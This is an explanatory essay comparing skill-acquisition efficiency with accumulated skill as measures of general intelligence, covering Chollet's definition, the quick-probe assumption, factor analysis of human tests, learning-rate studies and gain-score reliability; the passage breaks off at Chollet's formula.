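# Skill-acquisition efficiency and accumulated skill as measures of general intelligence

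## Two measures of general intelligence and the step from a few tests to a general claim

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody has set yet. A researcher who wants to measure it can set only a few, and so has to explain why success on those is evidence about the rest. There are two competing ways to measure it in machines. One treats general intelligence as efficiency in learning, so that the less a system needs in order to master something new, the more intelligent it is. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) benchmarks test for this with puzzles and games that should be new to the system. The other treats general intelligence as a broad stock of existing abilities and measures it with a test battery, a set of different tests whose scores the testers report together or combine. A 2025 definition of artificial general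 intelligence (AGI), for example, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used map of human cognitive abilities, and adds up the scores.

Both ideas go back to the early decades of AI research. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, which concerns only performance. John McCarthy, as José Hernández-Orallo later paraphrased him, conceived of AI as machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. François Chollet contrasts these definitions in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and finds both ideas in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 summary of some 70 definitions, which describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Achieving goals is a matter of performance, but doing well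 in environments that nobody has fixed in advance requires learning.

### Two systems with the same score

Two systems might each score 90 percent at sorting photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, system A after ten labelled photographs and system B after ten million. What can we infer from each score about how that system will do on the next task?

That depends on the task. If it consists of new photographs of the same mushrooms, the two scores are about equally informative and the training history hardly matters. If the task is to tell lichens apart after seeing a dozen labelled photographs, B's record gives almost no reason to expect success, because nobody has seen B learn anything from a dozen examples. A's record gives some reason, but not much, because A's designer may have built a mushroom handbook into the system. In that case, A needed the ten photographs only to find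 the right entries, and the handbook has none on lichens. If ten million photographs of lichens are available for training, B could again compete with A.

The 90 percent measures *skill*, which is how well a system performs a given task now, however it came to do so. *Accumulated skill* is the whole range of tasks a system can already perform, which testers usually score as a sum or average over domains. A and B differ in *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. *Priors* are what is built into a system or what it knows about a task before it starts the task, like the handbook. *Experience* is the information the system takes in about the task while learning it, here the ten or ten million photographs. Testers have to count both, because a tester who counts only the photographs will mistake a system with more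 prior knowledge for one that learns more efficiently.

The difference between the two measures matters, Chollet argues, because experimenters with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, which hides how well it would cope without them. His example is chess. We can safely take a person who plays chess at a high level to be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the only way to get good at it is to apply a general ability to learn. A chess program need not have acquired its skill that way, since it is a product of its programmers' intelligence. Chollet uses this to answer an old complaint in the field, that critics move the goalposts every time a machine masters something that used to count as thinking. In his view, the critics were right not to call the machines intelligent, because mastering the task hadn't shown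 that they had a general ability to learn, as it would have for a person.

Chollet concludes from the chess argument that no skill at any task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. The argument does not fully support this conclusion. It shows that one skill alone is poor evidence of general intelligence, but ten thousand unrelated skills might be better evidence, because at some point developing them one at a time may become harder than building a system that learns. Chollet's answer is that adding tasks to a benchmark does not change the kind of evidence it provides, as long as developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether this answer still holds when the number of skills becomes very large.

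### Preparation, contamination and validity

The best-known way for a score to mislead is *contamination*, exposure during training to the test items or to close copies of them. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than reasoning. But preparation can also make a score misleading when no items have leaked. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric analogy problems like those in human intelligence tests. As Chollet explains, a developer who knows the form of such problems can work out the solution in the abstract and write it into the program. The program's score then reflects the developer's reasoning.

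Chollet therefore distinguishes two senses in which a system can generalise, or handle new situations. In the weaker sense, the situation only has to be new to the system. In the stronger sense, which he calls developer-aware generalization, it must also be new to the system's developers. ANALOGY could meet the weaker standard on any problem it had not yet processed, but it showed little generalization by the stronger one. The stronger standard is much harder to check, because a tester can search training data for copies of the test items but has no comparable way to search what the developers had in mind.

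Both contamination and preparation threaten *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can give consistent results and still lack construct validity. Human intelligence tests depend on people not practising for them, a convention psychologists can mostly rely on. But a developer who wants a high score has good reason to train a system for the test, and machines can practise easily.

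### Dennett's quick-probe assumption

The problem of inferring general ability from a short test is older than any benchmark. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts his prediction that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Five minutes of typing samples very little of what a thinking being can do, and leaves out activities such as cooking, building bridges and looking after a child.

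The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) nevertheless defends the test in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985. The test relies on what he calls the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. (A *probe* is a test item or short test used as evidence about abilities it doesn't test.) Dennett thinks people who find the test too easy underestimate by orders of magnitude how much it demands. The judge may raise any subject and follow up on any answer, so the machine has to be ready for far more than any one conversation will cover.

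This defence covers only the test in its full form. Firschein (1986), describing the essay a year later in *Turing Tests*, reports its conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. If the organisers limit the conversation to one subject, a builder can prepare for that subject, and passing gives much less reason to think that the system could also do everything else.

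Dennett's own illustration is a test that counts a city as great if a visitor can find every amenity on a short list there. The amenities are good evidence of greatness because normally only a city with a great deal else going on has all of them. They don't themselves make a city great, so they stop being good evidence once a city sets out to acquire exactly what is on the list.

An example with invented figures shows how the evidence can weaken. Suppose ten of a hundred cities are great, and the list names an opera company, a natural history museum and a restaurant open at four in the morning. All ten great cities have everything on the list, and so do two others, by luck. A visitor who finds all three in a city can be 83 percent confident that it is great (ten out of twelve). Then 28 more ordinary cities learn of the list and acquire everything on it. Forty cities now have all three, and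 ten of them are great, so the chance that such a city is great falls to 25 percent. The list has not changed and every great city still has everything on it, but the visitor cannot tell from the list how many ordinary cities do too.

So a probe is good evidence only as long as it is harder, or at least rarer, to acquire the probed items alone than to acquire them along with everything they are supposed to indicate. This depends on builders and their incentives as much as on the test. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a machine built to track rats across a city. If that machine passed a Turing test, the result would be very strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody had designed it to pass. But nearly everyone who builds such machines has heard of the Turing test. The essay predicts that the first machines to pass will be ones built specifically to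 do so, and the same transcript from one of those would be much weaker evidence.

### The parts of an inference from probes

Every argument of this kind has a *sample* (the probes that someone set), a *conclusion* about untested tasks, and a *bridging assumption*, which must hold for success on the probes to show ability on those tasks. In the city example, the sample is the list, the conclusion is that the city is great, and the bridging assumption is that a city can get the items on the list only by being great. People who argue about a test often argue about whether the sample was long enough or hard enough when they really disagree about the bridging assumption.

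In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) sets out the reasoning behind the Turing test as a syllogism: anything that passes the test has produced a sensible sequence of replies, and anything that produces a sensible sequence of replies is intelligent. As stated, the second premise is false, because a machine that types at random has a minute chance of producing a sensible conversation. More tests, or longer ones, make such a fluke less likely, but they still only sample the machine's behaviour. The argument requires the machine to have the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever the judge might type, and Shieber asks how anyone could know of such a capacity from a sample.

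Shieber answers that passing the test is statistical rather than logical proof of a capacity to converse that does not rest on memorising everything in advance. He argues that this holds under very weak conditions on what can physically exist. He grants that a device could conceivably pass without intelligence, such as the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which stores a reply for every possible conversation. A bridging assumption therefore has to hold only for the systems that people actually build, not for every system that a philosopher can imagine. That makes it an empirical claim, and its truth can change from one decade to the next.

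Defining intelligence as whatever the test measures does not solve these problems. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* points out that this definition makes the test infallible by stipulation, so it becomes absurd to ask whether a device that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. We want to ask exactly those questions about a machine that may have prepared for the test. Under this definition, a high score also carries no information about anything except the score itself.

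It is better to state the bridging assumption and check it. Chollet says that anyone who makes a test should be able to state its assumptions, which broad abilities a good result would demonstrate, and how well the test predicts them, ideally with statistics. The natural way to check is with a *held-out task*, which the tester keeps out of the evidence and uses to check a prediction made from that evidence. If systems that do well on the probes also do well on held-out tasks, and systems that do badly on the probes do not, there is some reason to trust the bridging assumption, at least for similar tasks and systems.

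### Two candidate assumptions

Those who measure learning assume, roughly, that a system that learns the test's new tasks efficiently will learn other tasks efficiently too. This is attractive because it seems to cover skills as well. Chollet says that a system with the abilities that make for efficient learning in some domain should have no trouble developing the particular skills that belong to it. The assumption fails if efficient learning is limited to certain domains. A system might learn grid puzzles from three examples because its priors happen to suit grids, and then need as much data as any other system to learn bookkeeping. The assumption can also fail if the tester counts the examples correctly but misses the priors.

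Those who measure breadth need a different premise, that whoever has skills in all the listed domains also has skills in the others. This is fairly plausible for people, since someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. In a machine, the skills may have separate origins. If developers gathered data and trained the system for each domain on the list, success in ten domains may show only that they did this ten times, and performance in an eleventh will be as weak as the data for it. Chollet would exclude acquired abilities such as reading and writing from tests of generality because they are hard to distinguish from skills. That seems too strict for anyone who wants to know what a system can do today, since even a very quick learner who has never studied medicine can't yet do the work of a surgeon.

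The two assumptions support different conclusions. Efficient learning is evidence of what a system could come to do given the chance to learn, while breadth is evidence of what it can already do. A system could satisfy either assumption without satisfying the other. To test the claim about learning, researchers have to give the system an unfamiliar task and a measured amount of experience, then see how far it gets. To test the claim about breadth, they have to give it a task from outside the battery with no preparation.

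The same three questions apply to each of the eight cases below: what did the testers sample, what did they conclude about tasks they never set, and what had to be true for the sample to support that conclusion? Human intelligence tests come first because psychologists have been making this inference about people for more than a century.

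## Intelligence tests in people: why a short battery predicts so much

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists have replicated this pattern many times since, and Richard Haier, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, calls it "the most replicated finding in all of psychology" (quoted in Gurevich, 2024, *On a measure of intelligence*). Because of this pattern, a psychologist can give someone an hour of puzzles and questions and then predict, better than chance, how that person will do on work that looks nothing like the test.

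### A general factor worked out by hand

Suppose several hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, matrix puzzles (choosing the figure that completes a pattern) and digit span (repeating a list of digits from memory). The table below gives invented correlations between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

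| | Arithmetic | Matrices | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Matrices | | | 0.30 |

*Factor analysis* is a search for a smaller number of unobserved quantities that could have produced such a table. Spearman tried the simplest model, in which each score has a part that depends on one general factor, *g*, and a part specific to that test, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If Spearman's model is right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

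That is enough to find the loadings. The product of the vocabulary and arithmetic loadings is 0.56, that of vocabulary and matrices is 0.48, and that of arithmetic and matrices is 0.42. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the vocabulary loading, 0.64, so the vocabulary loading is 0.8. The other loadings must then be 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for matrices and 0.5 for digit span.

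Three suitable correlations always yield three loadings, so the calculation so far has barely tested the model. The two correlations it did not use provide a test. The model predicts 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for arithmetic and digit span, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for matrices and digit span, and both match the table. Correlations from real data match only roughly, so statisticians choose the loadings that fit best overall and add factors where one is not enough.

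Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores on that test that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, or about 44 percent on average. In real batteries the average is typically 40 to 50 percent.

We can use the same numbers to show why a battery can be short. If we put the four scores on a common scale and add them, the general part accumulates, because every test contains some of it, while the specific parts partly cancel. The correlation of the total with g is the sum of the loadings divided by the standard deviation of the total, which is 2.6/3.0, or 0.87. No single test correlates with g above 0.8. Four more tests with the same loadings would raise the total's correlation only to 0.93. Suppose the group then takes a new test with a loading of 0.6. The four-test total would correlate with it at 0.52 and the eight-test total at 0.56,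 and no battery of this kind, however long, could exceed 0.6. The battery predicts the new score only because the new test also loads on g, and most of its predictive value comes from the first few tests.

### What the factor leaves open

The general factor describes differences across a population. Nobody can extract it from one person's scores, because calculating the correlations between tests requires scores from multiple people.

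A good fit also doesn't prove that people have a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson objected to Spearman in 1916 that the evidence was less decisive than it looked, because the same correlations could arise without one. In his model, the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If vocabulary uses 64 percent of the elements and arithmetic uses 49 percent, the two tests will share some elements by chance, and the overlap produces a correlation of about 0.56, as in the table. The other loadings work in the same way.

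The difference hardly affects prediction, as long as the next test draws on the same pool of elements. But it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to treat g as a mechanism and expects to find that mechanism wherever a few test scores are high.

### The three levels of CHC theory

With more tests, one factor is no longer enough to explain the correlations. Two tests of remembering word pairs, for example, will correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g predict, so they need a factor of their own. Psychologists have organized such extra factors into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to more than a century of factor analyses of many different collections of tests and uses it as the basis for a score for machines.

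Narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind some examples), associative memory and spatial scanning, are at the bottom of the map. People's standings on these abilities correlate, and factor analysis of the correlations yields a smaller set of broad abilities, such as visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The broad abilities correlate as well, and the general factor at the top summarises what they share. The top level is the most disputed, even between two of the theory's namesakes. John Horn did not accept that a general factor was a real ability, while John Carroll, who reanalysed hundreds of older datasets, kept it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests nevertheless moved towards designs based on CHC theory in the late 1990s and 2000s.

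Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, can detect an ability only if people differ in it. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation in a noisy kitchen or notice that a friend is upset. A test that everyone passes does not correlate with any other test, so the analysis misses the ability it measures, however useful that ability is in daily life. CHC theory therefore describes well how people differ, but it may leave out abilities that a mind needs. This does little harm when testing people, because the tester can assume they have the universal abilities.

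### Fluid ability, crystallized ability and investment

Raymond Cattell, the C in CHC, thought that Spearman's g combined two abilities. *Fluid ability* is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, where earlier learning gives little help, and it is usually tested with matrix puzzles. *Crystallized ability* is knowledge and skill already learned, and vocabulary is the standard example. Reasoning on new problems tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up for decades. Cattell also tried to build tests that would not depend on what people had been taught. *The Measurement of Intelligence* (Eysenck, 1973) includes Cattell's paper "A Culture-Free Intelligence Test".

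Yet fluid and crystallized scores correlate strongly in most groups. Cattell explained this with his *investment theory*, which holds that people use their fluid ability to learn what their schools, families and interests expose them to, and that crystallized ability is the result. Someone who quickly works out the meanings of new words from context will know more words after fifteen years of reading than someone who does so slowly. On this theory, a vocabulary test gives evidence about learning ability even though it doesn't require any learning during the test.

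Vocabulary scores are good evidence of learning ability only if people had similar opportunities to learn. If one pupil learns six words per hour of reading and another learns four, then after a thousand hours each they know 6,000 and 4,000 words, and their scores rank them correctly by learning ability. But if the slower pupil reads for two thousand hours while the faster one still reads for a thousand, the slower pupil knows 8,000 words and scores higher.

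Skill is weaker evidence of learning speed when people's opportunities to learn differ more. In a simple model, skill is learning speed multiplied by opportunity, and the two are unrelated. If everyone has the same opportunity, skill and speed correlate perfectly. If opportunity varies as much between people as speed does, measured on a logarithmic scale, the correlation falls to 0.71. If it varies three times as much, the correlation is 0.32. Children in one school system probably have nearly equal opportunities. An immigrant child who takes the vocabulary test in a second language has had less opportunity to learn the words, and testers have long known that the score then means something different.

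### Predicting training and job performance

The most demanding check on a battery is whether it predicts anything outside testing. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of research on hiring and estimated that scores on general cognitive tests correlate 0.51 with job performance and 0.56 with success in job training. Personnel psychologists treated these estimates as settled for many years.

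Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimated correlation between test scores and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. The dispute is mostly about how to correct for a narrow range of scores. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees' scores vary little, and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers adjust the figure upwards to compensate. But many studies test existing employees who were not selected on the test, so their scores cover almost the full range and need little adjustment. Sackett and colleagues point out that earlier summaries had applied the same correction to all the studies. Before any corrections, the 0.51 estimate was 0.28.

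Critics reply that the revision also depends on debatable choices. They also object that most studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and that ability tests are much better at predicting how people perform in simulations of the work. The true correlation may therefore be higher than 0.31. Squaring each estimate gives the share of the differences in rated performance that test scores account for, which is about 26 percent on the old estimate and about 10 percent on the new one. A correlation of 0.31 is still useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but it is a weak guide to how any one of them will perform.

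The revision also changed how the methods rank. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists 1998 correlations of 0.48 for job knowledge tests and 0.51 for general cognitive tests, and revised correlations of 0.40 and 0.31. Tests of the skills people already have for the job now predict better than tests of general ability. But employers can use job knowledge tests only on applicants who have had a chance to learn the job. For novices, whose ability to learn matters most, the general test is still one of the few available.

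### Does the battery measure learning?

None of these results comes from observing people as they learn. Gagné (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, complained that intelligence testing had overshadowed research on how people differ in learning, and that psychologists could call intelligence "learning ability" only by an arbitrary definition. If intelligence is the ability to learn, people with high scores should gain more than others when everyone practises something new.

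Herbert Woodrow had checked this three decades earlier. *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (Woodrow, 1938) reports that 56 people practised seven tasks on 39 days. They added rows of long numbers, solved anagrams, wrote digits for letters according to a key that changed daily, reproduced patterns of spots, crossed out vowels under complicated instructions, estimated lengths, and drew small gates as fast as they could. They also took ordinary mental tests, including the Otis group intelligence scale. With practice, the average score rose from 47 to 86 in addition and from 34 to 51 in anagrams.

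Woodrow then ran a factor analysis on all the scores, with the gains as separate variables. One factor looked very much like general intelligence, since the Otis scale loaded 0.83 on it and the verbal analogies tests loaded above 0.8. Six of the seven gain scores had loadings on it between −0.21 and 0.01, which are hard to distinguish from zero in a group this small. Only the gain in crossing out vowels had a sizeable loading, 0.35. The gains also did not form a strong common factor of their own. The gain in addition loaded mainly on one factor, the gain in spot patterns on another and the gain in estimating lengths on a third. So people who improved a lot at one task did not reliably improve a lot at the others.

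Woodrow saw a serious weakness in his own data, which measured gains as differences in raw score. A step from 90 to 95 sums may take more ability than a step from 40 to 45, so if able people start high, raw gains will understate what they learned. He expected a better scale to change his conclusions considerably, and he left gain scores out of the analysis of his next experiment. Most of the tasks were also simple and repetitive, so practice may mainly have made people faster. The study gives good reason to doubt that intelligence tests measure improvement in general, but much less reason to think that they are unrelated to learning algebra.

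### Learning rates in online courses

Educational software has since let researchers follow learning attempt by attempt. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and language courses from elementary school to college. Researchers had divided each course into small skills, and the software recorded whether students got each step right and gave instruction after errors.

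Their model describes a student's progress on a skill as a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T$$

Here *p* is the chance that student *i* gets a step involving skill *k* right, and *T* is the number of earlier opportunities the student has had to practise that skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an average, a student adjustment and a skill adjustment. The second is the learning rate, with the same three parts. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. This removes part of Woodrow's problem with units, because a rise from 90 to 95 percent correct counts as a larger change than a rise from 50 to 55.

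Students started at very different levels, from about 55 percent correct in the lower half to about 75 percent in the upper half, but they improved at nearly the same rate, typically about 2.5 percentage points per practice opportunity. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 opportunities to reach 80 percent correct, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed about 8, and one at the 75th needed about 7.

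This is a problem for investment theory. If everybody learns at nearly the same rate, differences in accumulated skill must come mostly from differences in opportunity, and a vocabulary score reflects a person's past reading more than their ability to learn. Koedinger draws roughly this conclusion in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, attributing gaps in achievement to differences in learning opportunities.

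Other data seemed to support the finding. Staff of the company that makes MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program, applied the model to more than 15,000 students who used the program. They report in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* that learning rates again varied very little. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that students in general chemistry courses at two-year colleges also started with very different knowledge but learned at similar rates, whether their preparation in mathematics was strong or weak.

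But the estimate depends heavily on which attempts go into the model. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the original figures, then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the spread in starting level barely changed, while the spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118 percent.

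There are two likely reasons. One is that people usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to a hundred attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten, and a student's estimated rate depends on how long he or she practised. The other is that many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so those who struggle leave longer records, which dominate the data. In one college course, 16 percent of the practice sequences supplied 80 percent of the observations.

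Lee and colleagues also fitted the model separately to short and long sequences of attempts, and the results for a high-school geometry dataset differed widely. Among sequences of more than ten attempts, a student one standard deviation above the average learned about 1.4 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. Among sequences of ten or fewer, the ratio was about 3. Performance partly determined the length of a sequence, so neither ratio is a clean measurement of a trait. The data are compatible with students learning at very similar or very different rates.

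How much learning rates appear to differ also depends on the unit of experience. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, people took an online Python course over ten sessions, and the fastest got through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The faster learners also wrote more accurate programs at the end. That study measured progress per session, whereas Koedinger and colleagues measured it per attempt. A student who needs as many attempts as everyone else but takes half as long over each would have an ordinary learning rate per attempt but an exceptional one per session. The courses in Koedinger's data also broke the material into small steps and gave immediate feedback, which is likely to help slower students most. They were not designed to show how well a student works out an unfamiliar subject alone.

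### Why gain scores are unreliable

An obvious way to measure learning is to test people, teach them, test them again and subtract. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argue that the result is rarely useful, however much one adjusts it. Their main objection concerns *reliability*, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If *X* is the first score and *Y* the second, the reliability of the gain *D* = *Y* − *X* is, for separately administered tests,

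$$\rho_{DD'} = \frac{\sigma_X^2\,\rho_{XX'} + \sigma_Y^2\,\rho_{YY'} - 2\sigma_X\sigma_Y\,\rho_{XY}}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\sigma_X\sigma_Y\,\rho_{XY}}$$

where the σ are standard deviations, ρ<sub>XX′</sub> and ρ<sub>YY′</sub> are the reliabilities of the two tests, and ρ<sub>XY</sub> is the correlation between first and second scores.

Suppose both tests have an excellent reliability of 0.9, equal spread, and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The formula then gives the gain a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Half of the variation in apparent gains is noise, compared with a tenth of the variation in scores on each test. Subtraction removes most of the person's stable level, which the two scores share, but keeps the errors from both. The errors alone also make low starters look like fast learners, because someone who has bad luck on the first test will appear to have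 learned a lot by the second.

Zimmerman argues that this pessimistic verdict relies on misleading assumptions about the numbers that go into the formula, and that simple gain scores can be more useful than most researchers believe. One such assumption is that scores vary as much after teaching as before it. If people learn at different rates, their scores should spread out with practice. If the standard deviation is 10 before teaching and 15 after it, and everything else is as above, the reliability of the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

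Scores on Woodrow's addition task spread out greatly with practice, with the standard deviation rising from 11.3 to 21.2. Both the first and last scores were highly reliable, so even if they correlated at 0.8, the gain would have a reliability of about 0.9. Noise is therefore not a good explanation of why gains in addition were so weakly related to intelligence, although Woodrow's concern about units remains.

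*Dynamic testing* is an attempt to use gains in spite of these problems. Ordinary tests forbid help, but in a dynamic test the examiner gives a set of problems, teaches the person how to approach them, and scores the improvement on a second set, or offers graded hints and counts how many the person needs. The idea goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that two children with the same unaided score may differ widely in how much they can do with the same help. Reuven Feuerstein developed it in Israel for immigrant children, whose schooling had differed so much from that of other pupils that examiners could not tell from ordinary scores whether a child lacked ability or opportunity.

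Of the tests psychologists give people, this one comes closest to directly measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, because the examiner controls the experience and sees what the person does with it. It also has all the problems of gain scores. Half an hour of teaching produces small gains, which are mostly noise, and examiners differ in how well they teach. When the purpose is to choose people for a course or a job, Cronbach and Furby recommend predicting the outcome directly from the available scores, without estimating how much each person changed. That may well give better decisions, but it does not separate learning ability from the other reasons people succeed.

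### The conditions that people share

A human intelligence test samples someone's performance on an hour or two of varied problems to predict how they will do on other mental tasks *compared with other people*. The sample supports this prediction only if the other tasks share the general factor with the tested ones and the people being compared acquired their skills in roughly similar ways.

People satisfy the second condition more closely than it may appear. Their brains share the same basic structure, their senses are similar, they spend years in schools that teach much the same subjects, and the human lifespan limits how much anyone can study before the test. Within those limits, people who have accumulated more skill have probably also learned more easily, so total skill can serve as a proxy for learning ability, which psychologists have had great trouble measuring directly. However,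 the evidence for this proxy is indirect, and if the original estimates from the online courses are right, it is weaker than Cattell supposed.

The four tests from the invented table show what happens when the condition fails. If everyone receives the same coaching and gains the same number of points, scores rise, but the correlations don't change and the battery predicts as well as before. Suppose instead that people get separate coaching for each test, in amounts unrelated to their ability or to each other, and that this doubles the variation in each test. Every correlation in the table then halves, and the correlation between the battery total and the new, uncoached test falls from 0.52 to 0.43. If the coaching adds nine times the original variation, it falls to 0.23. The total still accurately records what people can do on the four tests, but it has lost most of its value for predicting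 a fifth.

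## Chollet's 2019 definition: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

Developers can prepare a machine separately for every task on a test, without the limits that schooling and lifespan place on how long a person can prepare. Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to remain valid under those conditions. He defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far it had to generalise.

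### How developers buy skill

Chollet's claim that developers can "buy" skill with priors is easy to accept, since nobody would call a chatbot intelligent if an engineer had typed in all its answers. The same claim about training data needs more argument, because a system that gets its skill from data has at least learned it.

Chollet's argument uses a simple learner, a table that stores situations along with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and returns its response. The new situation need not match exactly, so the table generalises a little, but how far it generalises depends only on how it measures similarity, not on how much data it has. If developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for a video game, they can fill the table until every situation closely resembles a stored one, and the table will play as well as they want.

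Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can play well with an unfamiliar character at the first attempt. Within days of the public getting access to the system, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

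We can't conclude from this that every system trained on a lot of data is brittle. Chollet thought the deep learning models of 2019 resembled the table, but he allowed that later methods might generalise better. We couldn't tell from a high score alone whether they did.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet distinguishes an *intelligent system* from the *skill program* it writes to respond to a task. For example, the algorithm that trains a neural network on a game is an intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program. In everyday speech, people say that the system that plays chess has the skill, without separating it from the system that produced it.

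A *task* produces situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. Training then repeats the same few steps:

1. The task generates a situation, such as a position on a chess board.
2. The intelligent system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be partial or delayed.
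5. The intelligent system updates its internal state, and the task updates its own.

When training ends, the system writes one last skill program. The program then responds to a new series of situations without further help from the system. *Skill* is the program's average total score over all possible evaluations. The tester sets the minimum skill that counts as solving each task.

A *curriculum* is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. It depends partly on the learner, because a response can affect what comes next. The *scope* is the set of tasks over which the tester measures intelligence. Each task has a value based on how much the tester cares about reaching its threshold.

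### Measuring information by the length of programs

Chollet compares priors with experience using a common unit from algorithmic information theory. The *algorithmic complexity* *H*(*s*) of a string of symbols *s* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The shortest program that prints the results of a trillion coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the string of results itself.

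*Relative complexity*, *H*(*s*₁ | *s*₂), is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*₁ when given *s*₂ as input. If *s*₂ is the first edition of a book and *s*₁ is the second, the program only has to contain the corrections. Since programs are strings, we can also use relative complexity to measure how much of one program we could get from another.

Let *Sol* be the shortest program that reaches the threshold on a task, and let *IS*₀ be the intelligent system before training. The system's priors are the share of *Sol* that it already supplies:

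$$P_{IS,T} = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

The measure of priors for a task lies between 0 and 1. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly affects it, so a chess player who has memorized a thousand recipes has about the same priors for chess as one who knows no recipes.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and does not yet have. At each step *t*, we ask how much the new data would shorten what is still missing from *Sol*, and then add up the steps:

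$$E_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol)}\sum_t \Big[H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t)\Big]$$

Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten of a hundred lessons. The other ninety add nothing to its experience. A slow learner needs all hundred, and all of them add to its experience, because information it has failed to absorb counts as new when it appears again. So experience, unlike priors, can exceed 1.

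*Generalization difficulty* is a measure of how far the situations after training differ from those in training. Let *TrainSol* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the curriculum. Then

$$GD_{IS,T,C} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the simplest program that works in training also works afterwards, the difficulty is zero. (Chollet describes this quantity in words as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, which the argument requires.) Including *IS*₀ makes the measure developer-aware, since anything the developers put into the system at the start also reduces the difficulty.

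The simplest program that fits the training data can fail on new data, even though scientists usually prefer simple explanations. In Chollet's example, the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if positive". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores the two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the label were "false", the results would be reversed, so the example gives no general reason to prefer longer programs.

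### The formula and a worked case

Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system over a scope is

$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \,\frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

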